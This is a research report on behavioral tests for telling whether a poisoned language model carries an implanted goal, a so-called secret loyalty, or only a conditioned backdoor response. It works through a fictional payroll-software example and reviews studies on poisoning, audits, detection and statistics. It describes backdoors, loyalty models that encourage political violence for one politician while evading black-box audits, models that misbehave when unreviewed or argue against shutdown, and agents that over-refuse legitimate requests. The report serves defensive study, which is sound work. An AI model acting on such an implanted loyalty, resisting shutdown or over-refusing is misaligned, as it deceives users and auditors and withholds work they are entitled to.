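# Behavioral tests for distinguishing implanted goals from conditioned responses in poisoned language models

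## What separates an implanted goal from a conditioned response

Data poisoning means adding chosen examples to a machine-learning model's training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. It works on large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, because they learn their behavior from patterns in enormous amounts of text. Much of that text comes from the public internet, where anyone can post. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, describe how a security researcher called Pliny the Liberator put malicious text into public code repositories that were used to train the model DeepSeek R1. Users could then bypass the model's safety guardrails. Attackers with inside access can also poison the mostly private datasets used for fine-tuning, the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

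Crude poisoning just makes a model worse, whereas a backdoor attack is more selective. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of attacks and defenses, describes a backdoor attack as targeted misbehavior that a trigger sets off while ordinary performance stays intact. The trigger is a cue in the input, such as a rare string of characters, a sentence, a writing style, a date, a topic, or a kind of user. The trained output, which security researchers often call the payload, is what the poisoned examples taught the model to produce in response. *On-policy distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel* (2026) repeats the usual account, in which a small number of poisoned samples creates a hidden association between the trigger and the trained output.

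An attacker may want to implant more than an association and make the model work for a principal, the literature's term for the person or organization whose interests the model is there to serve. A secret loyalty is an intentionally implanted and undisclosed disposition to advance a principal's interests. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) names a hostile state and an executive at an AI company as possible principals. It defines a secretly loyal model by its effects, as one whose outputs or actions advance the principal's interests without disclosure to operators, auditors or users. This definition leaves open how the model does so, and it covers both a model that repeats one advertisement for a company and a model that works out for itself how to win the company customers. The two can look alike in the situations that the attacker used for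 training.

### Three hypotheses about a poisoned model

Suppose an attacker poisons a general-purpose assistant so that it recommends payroll software from a fictional company, Arden, whenever payroll comes up. The poisoned examples look like ordinary conversations in which a small-business owner asks about paying staff and the assistant suggests Arden. After training, the assistant does the same with new users. A tester who notices the recommendation has at least three hypotheses to consider.

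The assistant may have acquired a fixed response, which ties one trigger to one output or a narrow family of outputs. For example, it produces the sentence about Arden when payroll comes up. The trigger can be a topic instead of an exact phrase, and the wording of the output can vary a little, but a fixed response consists only of the link between the two.

The model may instead have acquired a broad association, such as a generally warm tone toward Arden. This tone appears on many inputs the attacker never wrote, such as product comparisons, news summaries, and questions about good places to work. But it is still a response to cues, triggered by mentions of Arden whether or not the warmth helps Arden.

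The remaining possibility is an implanted goal, a disposition to choose whatever output the model expects to bring about a certain result. Here, that result is more customers for Arden. Recommending the software is then one method among several, and the model should stop recommending it when doing so no longer brings in customers.

Fixed responses and broad associations are both conditioned responses, because cues, not consequences, control them. Banerjee and Aarne similarly divide attacks that plant malicious behavior into systematic ideological bias, basic backdoors with trigger phrases, and sophisticated secret loyalties in which the model schemes for the attacker without needing a trigger. They classify attacks by sophistication, whereas the three hypotheses here are explanations of a behavior that a tester has already seen. Quite different attacks can produce behaviors whose explanations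 are hard to tell apart.

Associations can spread well beyond the training data, so wide generalization is not enough to show that a model has a goal. An assistant that praises Arden in fifty contexts its training data never covered may have learned only an association. Joe Kwon, in *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats*, discusses an attack called Phantom Transfer, in which one model, prompted to love the United Kingdom, writes short answers to general questions. The attackers delete every overt reference to the country and fine-tune a different model on what is left. The second model still picks up the sentiment and names the UK when asked for its favorite country. Kwon nonetheless sees a large gap between this model and one that covertly reasons about how to advance British interests. Wide generalization can even be evidence against the goal that an attacker intended.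 When Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained a model to favor one politician and left out the counterexamples, the model also favored similar politicians.

Personas also show why broad generalization doesn't establish that a model has a goal. A commenter on Kwon's post cites work from Owain Evans's team, who fine-tuned a model on harmless-looking biographical details of Adolf Hitler, such as the name of his dog, without ever giving his name. The model worked out who the details described and answered as Hitler, but only when the request carried a particular formatting cue. A persona like that comes with opinions on nearly every subject, so the replies will generalize very widely whether or not the model chooses any of them to bring about a result.

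### A working definition

In this report, behavior is goal-directed when the choice of output depends on what the output would bring about and on whether that result is worth having. This working definition comes from research on animal learning. The closest equivalent in the literature on poisoned models is a remark by Kwon, who calls the ordinary backdoor "an executed reflex, rather than goal-directed behavior."

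Both halves of the definition matter because a goal-directed model should respond if its action stops producing the outcome or if the outcome loses its value. Suppose the user has just signed a five-year contract with another vendor and cannot leave it. Recommending Arden now would not win a customer, so a model whose goal is to win customers for Arden has no reason to do it. Now suppose the user is free to buy, but Arden loses money on every new account. The recommendation would still win a customer, but one not worth having. A conditioned response should persist in both cases because the topic is still payroll.

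A little notation makes this exact. Write p(r | a) for the probability the model assigns to result r if it gives output a, and v(r) for the worth of that result. A goal-directed model tends toward the output with the highest expected worth:

Σ p(r | a) · v(r), summed over the possible results r.

With an implanted goal, a large enough change in p or v changes the preferred output. A conditioned response depends only on the cues, so changing p or v while the cues stay the same does not change the output. "Worth" here means only the ranking of results that would make sense of the model's choices, and implies nothing about feelings or experience.

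This definition is hard to apply to language models because everything a model learns about its situation during a conversation arrives as text, so nobody can change the consequences of an output without also changing the input. For example, news that Arden loses money on each customer changes what a recommendation would achieve, but it also puts gloomy words near the name "Arden," which might weaken a conditioned association. The tester therefore needs a matched control, a comparison prompt that differs only in the factor under study. Here, that could be equally gloomy news about Arden that doesn't change how much a new customer is worth. If both pieces of news suppress the recommendation equally, the tester has found that the model is sensitive to tone.

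Kwon concedes in a footnote that the line between learned association and goal-directed reasoning is somewhat fuzzy. A model could write out a goal by rote, which would be a learned association, and then act on that text, which would be goal-directed. Under the working definition, such a model has an implanted goal as long as its final choices follow results, though inspecting its internals might reveal nothing that resembles a stored goal.

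### What each hypothesis predicts

The hypotheses predict the same behavior in the training situation, so testers have to examine the model outside it. They can change the means available to the model, the value of the result, the context, or the question they ask the model. The predictions for Arden are as follows.

| Change | Fixed response | Broad association | Implanted goal |
|---|---|---|---|
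| Means: the assistant can only fill in a scoring sheet for vendors | Normal scores, or the usual recommendation in the wrong place | Friendly remarks about Arden, whether or not they affect the ranking | Higher scores for Arden on whichever criteria decide the ranking |
| Value: Arden now loses money on every new customer | The same recommendation as before | Continued warmth, perhaps cooler if the news sounds bad | No recommendation, or one for another vendor |
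| Context: the assistant comments on a data-storage rule that would hurt Arden, and nobody mentions payroll or Arden | Nothing unusual | Nothing unusual, unless the text resembles something the warmth attaches to | Comments against the rule, if the model knows what it would do to Arden |
| Question: the tester asks whether the assistant favors any vendor, and why | Stock reasons such as price, and no account of an aim | Open liking for Arden, with no plan behind it | An admission of the aim, or a denial if admitting it would hurt Arden |

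These predictions are idealized. Asking the model is the weakest test, because an implanted goal is consistent with both admission and denial. The means row provides stronger evidence, since a fixed response to a payroll question gives the model no instructions for a scoring sheet. A null result on that test is still hard to interpret. The model may have the disposition but fail to see that the sheet offers an opening, or, as in Kwon's picture of a loyal model, it may judge acting too risky.

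The value row assumes that the model favors whatever is good for Arden. An attacker might instead have implanted the cruder goal of signing up as many Arden customers as possible, and a model with that goal would keep recommending the software even as Arden went bankrupt. The tester would see that bad news didn't change the behavior and might wrongly conclude that it was a fixed response. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* draws a related distinction between an AI that promotes animal welfare for its own sake, and happens to please a principal who shares the concern, and an AI that promotes it because the principal cares about it. The paper counts only the second as a secret loyalty. Similarly, a model might recommend Arden only because it steers small firms toward cheap software and Arden is the cheapest. That model has a goal, but it isn't loyalty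 to Arden, and a tester could detect this by checking whether the model switches to another product when Arden's prices rise.

The same essay lists several forms a loyalty might take, and they fall on both sides of the working definition. Promoting the principal's interests even when this sets back other aims is goal-directed. Favorable sentiment alone, such as flattering the principal or believing the principal too readily, can be a broad association. Working harder for the principal than for anyone else is ambiguous, because a password or other sign of identity could simply trigger extra effort, and any goal involved might then belong to the person giving the instructions.

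### One spectrum or two kinds

Researchers have mostly classified implanted behaviors by breadth. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, Forethought's summary of the paper by Kwon and colleagues, describes two dimensions of breadth. Activation breadth runs from a narrow trigger that the attacker defines to the model's own continuous assessment of context. Action-space breadth runs from a single fixed action to actions that the model chooses using its own judgment.

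Separating activation from range of actions is useful because one can be narrow while the other is broad. The Arden backdoor, read as a fixed response, is narrow in both. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) describes a secret loyalty with a password, in which a model behaves normally until the password appears and then pursues a hidden goal. Its activation is as narrow as any backdoor's, but its range of actions is broad, so finding an exact trigger phrase does not rule out a goal behind it. The same note also describes a loyalty without a password, which the model pursues all the time. The reverse of the password case is also conceivable, since a model could assess every conversation for a good moment and then only ever insert the same sentence about Arden.

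Lamerton and Roger's diagram places backdoors, narrow secret loyalties and full secret loyalties on a single spectrum rather than on two axes. According to its caption, a fixed-trigger backdoor becomes a kind of secret loyalty as the malicious behavior activates in more circumstances. The blog version of the paper, *narrow secret loyalty dodges black box audits*, calls secret loyalties "a specific kind of backdoor." It places the models from the experiment in the middle of the spectrum. Their activation conditions are more flexible than a fixed trigger, and the researchers defined their behaviors beforehand.

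Kwon thinks an implanted goal differs in kind from a conditioned response. In a standard backdoor, the attacker specifies both the trigger and the behavior at training time. In a secret loyalty, the attacker specifies a general goal, "advance X's interests," and the model determines which actions serve it. To do this, the model has to represent who X is and what X wants, notice opportunities, judge the risk of detection, and pick an action that fits the case. Kwon grants that backdoor research has moved well past fixed strings. Some attacks generate a different trigger for each input, some respond to meaning, and some make robots carry out multi-step malicious plans. But he argues that the attacker still writes the behavior in advance. An assistant that reacts to the whole topic of payroll is more flexible than one that reacts to a code word, but it still doesn't decide what to do.

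Banerjee and Aarne complicate both positions. In a footnote, they say that basic backdoors and sophisticated loyalties differ mainly in the capability of the model, since the method of attack may be identical. The same poison could produce a simple bias in one model and scheming in a more capable successor. If that is right, a tester cannot determine which hypothesis is true by reading the poisoned data.

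The commenter who raised the Hitler persona challenges Kwon by arguing that he is describing a conditional change of persona, which experiments have shown to be easy to produce. A capable model already knows who the Chinese Communist Party is, roughly what it wants and how a secret loyalist would behave. Kwon accepts that the model has this knowledge, but replies that training would still have to supply a robust disposition to pursue the principal's interests. He sees an important gap between simulating a known figure on cue and reasoning strategically on someone's behalf. Playing a role doesn't obviously rule out having a goal, though. A model playing a loyal agent may choose its outputs by their results for as long as the role lasts, and under the working definition that is goal-directed behavior activated by a trigger. A persona that supplies only opinions and a tone of voice is a broad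 association.

The spectrum view seems right that breadth comes in degrees and that real attacks will fall between the extremes. Dependence on results may also come in degrees, since a model might consider consequences when it writes code and ignore them in small talk, but it is separate from breadth. Widening the Arden backdoor's trigger until it fires on every business question would move it along Lamerton and Roger's spectrum without making its outputs depend more on whether Arden gains. On the narrow question of what makes a loyalty goal-directed, Kwon's argument is stronger.

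### What a defender has to look for

A fixed response gives the defender something definite to find. Kwon describes Neural Cleanse, a detection method for models that sort inputs into categories. For each category, it computes the smallest change to an input that would make the model choose that category. A backdoor creates a shortcut to one category, so that category needs an unusually small change. The method can therefore expose the backdoor even if the defender doesn't know the trigger or the malicious behavior beforehand. A suspected trigger is also easy to confirm, because the defender can run an input that contains it and check the output.

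Broad associations can be even easier to detect. Banerjee and Aarne rate systematic political bias as the least worrying of their categories because it shows up consistently, and evaluators can bring it out by repeatedly prompting the model on sensitive topics.

An implanted goal may have no fixed trigger for a defender to reconstruct, because the model acts when it judges that conditions are favorable. There is also no predefined list of bad outputs to watch for. But Kwon points out that while a trigger could be almost anything, only so many states, companies and individuals are plausible principals, and "is this model loyal to Arden?" is at least a well-formed question. Answering it takes far more work than trying out a trigger, because the defender has to test the model across many contexts and distinguish systematic favoritism from noise.

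The amount of poisoned data needed may also differ. Kwon cites research showing that 250 malicious documents can backdoor models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. He expects a generalizing loyalty to need substantially more, which would give data filters more chances to catch the poisoned documents. The commenter expects a fairly small amount to be enough. Neither offers an experiment to settle this, and Kwon calls the size of the difference an open empirical question.

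A defender who mistakes a fixed response for a goal will run a long audit of a model that needed only one trigger removed. The opposite mistake is worse, because blocking every recommendation of Arden would stop a fixed response completely, but a model with an implanted goal could still bias a scoring sheet or a draft regulation in Arden's favor, and the defender would have lost the one symptom that was easy to see.

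## Establishing what was implanted, with controls

Before asking why the payroll assistant recommends Arden, a tester has to know how often it does so, on which inputs it doesn't, and whether the poisoned data caused the behavior. The later tests all look for a change in the behavior, which is hard to detect without a baseline. If the assistant recommends Arden in only a third of payroll conversations, the lack of a recommendation after bad news about the company may have nothing to do with the news.

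### What ordinary backdoor evaluations measure

Security researchers have standard measurements for backdoors. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) explains them with a small model that answers questions such as "What is the capital of Peru?" Normal training teaches the model to answer correctly even if the user suggests a wrong city. The attacker puts the phrase "Quartz ledger:" before some training questions and changes their answers to match the user's suggestion. The attack success rate is the share of test questions with the phrase on which the model adopts the wrong suggestion. Clean accuracy is the share of test questions without the phrase that the model answers correctly. A working backdoor has a success rate near 100% and leaves clean accuracy unchanged (about 88% here), because the model's owner would notice a drop.

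*SilentCall* (2026) adds measures of concealment for agents that call software tools. These include how often the model mentions the malicious tool call in its reply and how often it makes that call alongside the one the user asked for, where people are less likely to spot it.

*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of evaluation to roughly 800 backdoored models, built from six base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The attacks make a model comply with harmful requests, label harmful prompts as safe, turn negative in tone, or speak badly of one famous person. The triggers range from the single word "pls" to the famous person coming up in conversation. Hughes and colleagues call a backdoor stealthy if only the intended trigger sets it off and a defender has trouble both noticing any change in the model and bringing out the behavior in an audit. They also check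 that the model still does well on ordinary benchmarks.

Their results show that a tester can't assume a poisoning recipe worked. For some combinations of attack and base model, even the strongest backdoor usually failed. The attack on safety labels succeeded on 100% of triggered prompts in three of the base models, but on only 15% in Llama-3.1-8B. The negative tone appeared in 85% of triggered replies from Qwen3-4B, but in only 5% from OLMo-3-7B.

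A high success rate can mislead too. Hughes and colleagues inserted thousands of random vocabulary items into prompts for the Qwen3-4B safety classifier, and 97% of the items flipped the label, so the planted trigger was not unusual in doing so. In another model, they trained the backdoor on phrases that referred to Joe Biden, such as "POTUS Joe." The names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama also activated it, with success rates of up to 97%.

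These measurements estimate how likely the model is to recommend Arden when payroll comes up and when it doesn't. They don't test whether the recommendation depends on what it would achieve, so they can't show whether the model has a goal. Under all three hypotheses, the assistant could recommend Arden every time payroll comes up and never otherwise.

In ToxScreen, the poisoned model's stealth comes directly from its training data. Alongside each set of poisoned examples, the researchers include the same instructions without the trigger, paired with normal answers. This teaches the model when to misbehave and when not to, so neither behavior requires a goal, even though hiding looks purposeful.

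### The narrow loyalty models

Lamerton and Roger took similar measurements on model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known flaw so that researchers can study it. They fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-Instruct, an open family of chat models, in sizes of 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. Each fine-tuned model was supposed to encourage a user toward extreme action, such as political violence, if the user already leaned that way and the action would benefit one politician, called A in the paper. In every other conversation, it was supposed to act like a normal assistant.

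The training file held about 60,000 synthetic conversations. Some were counterexamples in which the model refuses, either because the user has no extreme intentions or because a different politician would benefit. One extra 7B model was trained on the positive examples alone. Three more were trained on files in which ordinary chats diluted the poisoned conversations to 12.5%, 6.25% or 3.125% of the total.

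For the evaluation, a different language model wrote new conversations with new kinds of users and writing styles, so memorized wording would not have helped much.

| Model | Encourages extreme action for A (200 conversations) | Holds back when the condition is absent (200) | Holds back for another politician (100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 70.0% | 98.0% | 99% |
| 7B | 69.5% | 98.5% | 100% |
| 32B | 70.0% | 97.5% | 100% |
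| 7B, positives only | 77.0% | 78.0% | 81% |
| 7B, diluted to 12.5% | 61.5% | 100% | 100% |
| 7B, diluted to 6.25% | 64.5% | 98.5% | 100% |
| 7B, diluted to 3.125% | 55.5% | 100% | 100% |

Dilution did little to weaken the attack. The three diluted models each saw about 48,000 poisoned examples, so these runs show the effect of adding harmless text but not how few poisoned examples would be enough.

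The positives-only model is the most informative of the seven. A tester who checked only the first column would have called it the most successful. Its 78% in the next column is an average over two kinds of conversation. The model misfired in 5 of 100 cases when users had no extreme views, and in 39 of 100 when they had extreme views directed *against* A. Lamerton and Roger conclude that the model had learned to respond to extreme content concerning A, whether or not A stood to gain. It also misfired for other politicians, mostly those similar to A, at rates ranging from 9 in 17 conversations about one figure to 0 in 11 about another.

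The counterexamples fixed this in the main models, but they did so by showing the models directly which conversations to refuse. The near-perfect selectivity of those models is therefore a trained output like any other. It shows that the behavior is specific to A, but it can't show that the models work out who would benefit.

Scoring errors inflate some of these rates. A language model judged every conversation, and when the researchers labeled 50 of them by hand, they disagreed with the judge on five. All five were false positives for loyalty. Two of them were among 14 conversations that the judge had scored as encouraging action for A. If that error rate held throughout, a reported 70% would really be about 60%, though 14 conversations is a very small sample. For the positives-only model, Lamerton and Roger estimate that the true misfire rate on other politicians is closer to 13% than 19%.

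### What happened in the audits

The loyalty appeared much less reliably when auditors had to draw it out. Lamerton and Roger ran black-box audits, in which the auditor sees only the model's inputs and outputs, and varied the auditor's prior knowledge across five levels. At the lowest level the auditor knew only that models can have hidden objectives, and at the highest the auditor knew both the politician and the condition.

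Some of these audits used fixed prompts. The researchers asked the model about its loyalties, began its answer for it, gave it a fake private scratchpad, removed the chat format, or let it write both sides of the conversation. These techniques exposed nothing at the three lowest levels, even though auditors at the third already knew the activation condition. Once the auditors knew the politician, direct questions to the 7B model worked best, succeeding in 5 of 30 attempts.

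The others used Petri, an automated auditing tool in which one AI system plays a user and tries out scenarios on another. At the ceiling, Petri played angry supporters of A who were willing to take extreme action. People who read the transcripts found the loyal behavior in 8 of 20 audits of the 1.5B model, 10 of 20 for the 7B model, 8 of 20 for the 32B model, and 14 of 20 for the positives-only model. These counts give the 40–70% range the paper reports.

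The paper gives a range of 0–3% for the diluted models, pooling 100 audits per model across all five levels of knowledge. At the ceiling alone, the counts were 0, 3 and 0 out of 20, so the rate for the 6.25% model was 15%. That is still far below its 64.5% rate on the written test conversations. Someone who tested this model only through Petri would have had very little behavior to study.

The untrained 1.5B model, which had seen no poisoned examples, looked loyal in 14 of 20 ceiling audits, more often than the version trained to be loyal. This is probably because small models have weak safeguards and help many people who ask for harmful things. Petri simulated only supporters of A, so a model that would help anyone looked loyal to A.

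This affects how to read the table above, because the published results on the written conversations cover only fine-tuned models. The untrained 1.5B model might also have encouraged 70% of extremists there, whichever politician they supported. In that case, fine-tuning could have produced the table's figures just by teaching the model to refuse everyone except A's supporters, so training would have created the selectivity but not the encouragement. This is less plausible for the larger models, whose transcripts showed a clearer difference. Running the untrained models on the same conversations would show whether the encouragement was there before fine-tuning.

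Swapping in other politicians gives better evidence. When the researchers repeated the ceiling audit of the 7B model with four alternatives to A, A stood out on three of Petri's four automated scores. The fixed prompts exposed the behavior in 18% of 50 attempts for A and in 4–8% for the others. The model seems to favor A, though the uncertainty ranges overlap at these sample sizes.

A tester with access to the training data can more easily establish that an attack took place. Lamerton and Roger had another language model rate 100 random conversations from each training file for how concerning they were. Among those with the top rating, 5 of 7 were poisoned at the 12.5% dilution, 3 of 5 at 6.25%, and 1 of 3 at 3.125%. Finding even one poisoned conversation would justify an investigation. The tester would also learn from it which situations the attacker used, and the later tests depend on going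 outside those situations.

### What slow learning shows

Lamerton and Roger also trained an ordinary backdoor for comparison, using the same 7B model and training setup. The trigger was the sentence "I'm getting fed up with this sunset," and the trained output was a declaration of love for A. The backdoor emerged abruptly between 640 and 832 training samples and worked every time by 896. The loyalty reached its 70% only after training on the whole file of about 60,000 samples.

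The loyalty to A needed more training examples than the backdoor, but this difference doesn't show that the model acquired a goal, because the two tasks differ in several other ways. For the backdoor, the model has to recognize one exact sentence and produce a few words. For the loyalty, it has to judge a user's intentions over several turns, identify who would benefit, and write detailed advice that its earlier safety training taught it to refuse. Much of the loyalty's training file also consists of cases in which the loyalty should not activate. Lamerton and Roger attribute the gap to the complexity of the behavior. Their comparison rules out only the training setup as the cause.

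Other results support the same conclusion. The backdoors in ToxScreen ranged from near-total failure to complete success on the same base model, and this variation can be explained without assuming that any of them implanted a goal. OLMo-3-7B learned to mislabel harmful prompts perfectly but hardly learned the negative tone.

A better comparison would be a model trained on an equally intricate rule that serves nobody. For instance, the attacker could train the payroll assistant to recommend whichever vendor has the shortest name, but only to worried owners of firms with fewer than twenty employees, and always in a paragraph that mentions two product features. If the model needed as many examples to learn this rule as to learn loyalty to Arden, slow learning would not be evidence of a goal. If the loyalty took far more examples, that would be weak evidence that the model had learned more than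 an intricate rule. Lamerton and Roger did not train a model like this.

The ordinary backdoor was also imprecise at first. At around 1,000 samples, the model produced declarations of love for A on 21% of inputs that lacked the trigger, and this rate fell to 1% only by 16,000 samples. A tester who received the model at around 1,000 samples might have mistaken a half-learned fixed response for a broad association.

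### Deciding in advance what counts as present

Researchers who test a known model organism usually take its label on trust. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, checked first. They wanted to try a new detection method on AuditBench, a public set of models with implanted hidden behaviors, and they preregistered two criteria, meaning that they wrote them down before looking at the results:

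- On prompts that should set off the behavior, the model must show it more than 50% of the time.
- It must also do so clearly more often than Qwen3-14B, the model it was made from. The lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the difference must exceed 20 percentage points.

Only 7 of the 13 models passed. The six that failed included the one labeled "secret loyalty," which is supposed to tilt policy analysis subtly toward Russian interests. The behavior may still be present but too faint for this judge to detect, or the prompts may not have suited it. But a tester who then changed the value of the result for this model and saw no effect would have learned nothing about goals.

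The two criteria prevent different mistakes. A model that shows the behavior 60% of the time passes the 50% threshold, but if the untrained model shows it 55% of the time, poisoning has added almost nothing. The 1.5B loyalty model would have failed both criteria in the ceiling audits, at 40% against 70% for its untrained version. It exceeds 50% on the written conversations, but the margin can't be checked without figures for the untrained model.

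The detection method itself, limited-parameter finetuning, works by further training. The tester fine-tunes the suspect model on blatant examples of a behavior but updates only a small random share of its trainable weights, usually 3–25%. A model that already has the behavior somewhere in its repertoire should pick it up faster under this restriction. To compare models fairly, Kane and colleagues divide the result by what training without the restriction achieves:

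R = (score after limited training) / (score after training all the trainable weights)

A high R suggests that the behavior was already there. The open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, for example, was known to claim, on rare occasions, that it had run code when it had not. With 5% of the weights involved, R was 0.64 for that behavior. It was 0.00 for lashing out at users and for recommending hard drugs, which an earlier large search had failed to find in the model.

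Limited-parameter finetuning also detected behaviors that ordinary audits missed. Kane and colleagues trained five models to misbehave only when the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions, suggested that nobody would review the answer. Ten kinds of prompt attack failed to distinguish these models from harmless controls, but limited-parameter finetuning distinguished all five pairs. It also distinguished all seven of the accepted AuditBench models from Qwen3-14B, even though the finetuning examples were only related to the hidden behavior. For the model whose hidden behavior is skepticism of AI laws, for instance, the examples dismissed companies' internal safety checks.

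This makes the method useful for detecting a behavior, but not for identifying what produces it. The training examples are outputs, and R measures how easily the model can be trained to produce them. A fixed response, a broad association and an implanted goal could each make recommendations of Arden easier to train. The method gave a similar signal for a model that argues against its own shutdown and for Gemma3-27b-it, which sounds distressed when it keeps failing at puzzles, though few people would call sounding distressed a goal. The method also doesn't recover the trigger, so the tester still has to find out when the behavior occurs. Kane and colleagues have not established how often it gives false positives or misses a behavior.

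### The controls a tester needs

Each control either rules out one innocent explanation for the behavior or checks that the test could have detected a goal if there was one. The controls for the payroll assistant would be as follows.

| Control | In the Arden case | What it checks |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | The assistant before the attack, on the same prompts | Whether it recommended Arden anyway |
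| Clean fine-tune | A copy trained on the same conversations without the poisoned ones | Whether the extra training, not the poison, changed the behavior |
| Wrong principal | A rival vendor in Arden's place | Whether the model promotes any vendor that comes up |
| Absent condition | Similar questions from business owners about invoices or hiring | Whether payroll is really the cue |
| Rule without a beneficiary | A copy trained on an arbitrary rule of similar complexity | Whether the test mistakes a complex response for a goal |
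| Open instruction | The untrained assistant, told in its system prompt to win customers for Arden | Whether the test can detect a goal at all |

Clean fine-tunes are now a fairly common control. Hughes and colleagues trained one for every configuration in their benchmark. In *SilentCall*, the clean copy was trained on the same conversations without the poisoned half. It matched the poisoned models in accuracy and differed only in how often it made the malicious call, so the researchers could trace the trigger to the poisoned data.

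The more closely a control prompt matches the test prompt, the easier it is to interpret a difference in the responses. One AuditBench model praises the work of Anthropic's researchers and gives everyone else ordinary feedback. In the paired prompts that Kane and colleagues give for this model, the user describes a badly designed safety test, and the only difference is that the user works at Anthropic in one version and at OpenAI in the other. Any difference in the feedback must come from the employer's name. For the model that objects to harming animals, one prompt asks about rat traps and the other about draining a wet garage. These prompts differ in nearly everything, including whether the request could upset anyone, so a difference in the responses is harder to interpret.

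Testers are most likely to leave out the open-instruction control, in which the untrained assistant is explicitly told to pursue the goal, and the goal tests depend on this control most. Suppose the poisoned assistant keeps recommending Arden to a user who is locked into another contract. This suggests a conditioned response only if the untrained assistant behaves differently when told to win customers for Arden. If it does the same thing, the model may not see that the contract matters. In that case, the test was too hard for the model, and its result is not evidence about what the attacker implanted.

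Li and Shi (2026) offer a template in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, although they were not studying poisoning. They tell an agent to represent a principal, such as someone selling a used car, while a second party pressures it to reveal the seller's lowest price. They run the same cases with and without instructions about loyalty to show what the instructions add. They also include requests from the principal that the agent should fulfill, such as summarizing the seller's own notes, so that an agent can't score well by refusing everything.

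Of 13 leading models, three had failure rates above 50%, almost entirely because they refused legitimate requests. On the main set of cases, these three ignored a proper instruction in 67% of conversations and leaked private information in 3%. Counting leaks alone would have made them look like the most loyal agents in the study. A tester could make the same mistake when an assistant stops recommending Arden after the situation changes. The assistant may have stopped because the recommendation no longer helps Arden, or it may have stopped recommending anything, so testers need to count refusals separately.

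Open loyalty is also imperfect in capable models. In *Loyal Agents*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5.5 disclosed a user's budget and lease constraints while negotiating a rental on the user's behalf. They point out that loyalty is hard to judge from surface behavior, because whether a disclosure does harm depends on how the other side can use it. A tester should therefore compare the poisoned assistant's behavior with the instructed assistant's, not with that of an ideal agent that always finds the best move for Arden.

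If the instructed assistant passes, that kind of model can pass the test, and a failure by the poisoned model is some evidence against an implanted goal. This evidence is limited because the instructed assistant is given its goal in every conversation, whereas a poisoned model would have to act on something it absorbed in training. An implanted goal could therefore be real and still have a weaker effect.

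### How many conversations are enough

The ceiling audits had 20 conversations per model, and the arithmetic shows how little that can settle. A Wilson interval gives the range of true rates that fit an observed count, and it works reasonably well for small samples. For an observed rate p̂ in n trials, with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its ends are

[ p̂ + z²/2n ± z · √( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n).

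The trained 1.5B model produced 8 loyal-looking audits out of 20, which gives a range of 22% to 61%. The untrained version produced 14 out of 20, which gives 48% to 85%. The ranges overlap, and Fisher's exact test, a standard check for small counts, gives p ≈ 0.11, so the data don't firmly show that the untrained model had the higher rate. They also show no sign that training raised the rate. Combining the two intervals puts the effect of training between a fall of 54 percentage points and a rise of 1.

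The diluted models that never activated in 20 ceiling audits could still have a true activation rate of up to 16%.

Planning runs in the other direction, from the difference a tester wants to detect to the number of trials. To tell a true rate p₁ from a true rate p₂, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of catching a real difference, each arm of the comparison needs about

n = 7.85 · [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / (p₁ − p₂)².

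Distinguishing a 20% rate from a 40% rate takes 7.85 × 0.40 / 0.04, or roughly 80 conversations per arm. With 20 per arm, the tester would detect that difference only about a quarter of the time. Distinguishing 40% from 50%, the observed gap between the 1.5B and 7B models at the ceiling, would take nearly 400 per arm.

These figures assume that the conversations are independent. The audits with fixed prompts used ten prompts, each sampled three times, for 30 answers. If answers to the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5, for example, those 30 give only about as much information as 15 independent answers, and the upper limit for a count of zero rises from 11% to 20%. Adding new prompts therefore reduces the uncertainty more than sampling the same prompts again.

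Searching for an unknown principal also takes more conversations. Lamerton and Roger suggest running an audit for every combination of plausible principal and activation condition and comparing the rates. Ten of each makes 100 combinations, which would take 8,000 conversations at 80 per audit. If each audit had a 5% false-positive rate, about five combinations would test positive by chance, so the tester would have to set a stricter threshold or retest the combinations that tested positive.

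The goal tests need even larger samples because they compare changes. Suppose news that Arden loses money on every customer cuts the assistant's recommendation rate from 40% to 20%, while equally bad news that doesn't affect how much a customer is worth to Arden has no effect. Measuring the assistant before and after each piece of news requires four sets of conversations, and the uncertainty in all four adds up. Detecting the 20-point difference between the two changes takes about 173 conversations in each set, or nearly 700 in all.

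## Testing whether the model finds other means to the same end

Psychologists have long treated flexible means as a sign of purpose. In *The Principles of Psychology*, finished in 1890, William James (1918) compares iron filings with Romeo. The filings fly straight to a magnet, just as Romeo would walk straight to Juliet if nothing stood between them. If a card covers the magnet's poles, the filings press against it forever, although they could reach the magnet by going around the edge. Romeo climbs over a wall that stands in his way. The filings' path is fixed, and whether they reach the magnet depends on accident, but with Romeo "it is the end which is fixed, the path may be modified indefinitely."

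In an ordinary payroll conversation, nothing stops the assistant from recommending Arden either, so the tester has to see what it does when it can't recommend Arden directly.

James describes an experiment that resembles the tests in this section. Physiologists put acid on the right knee of a headless frog, and the frog wiped it off with its right foot. When they amputated that foot, the frog often used the left one. Pflüger and Lewes argued that no mere trigger mechanism would do this, since a gun with an empty right barrel doesn't fire the left barrel instead. James reports the argument without endorsing it. He notes that the stump sometimes just moves through the air, and in the next chapter he compares the regularity of the frog's movements to a jumping jack's.

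A second reflex that takes over when the first fails to remove the acid would explain the use of the left foot without assuming a purpose. Similarly, an attacker can plant two responses in a model as easily as one, and a broad association can produce many outputs that nobody planned, so one substitute behavior is weak evidence of a goal. The evidence gets stronger as the substitutes become more numerous and less like anything in the poisoned data.

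### Moving the model to a new situation

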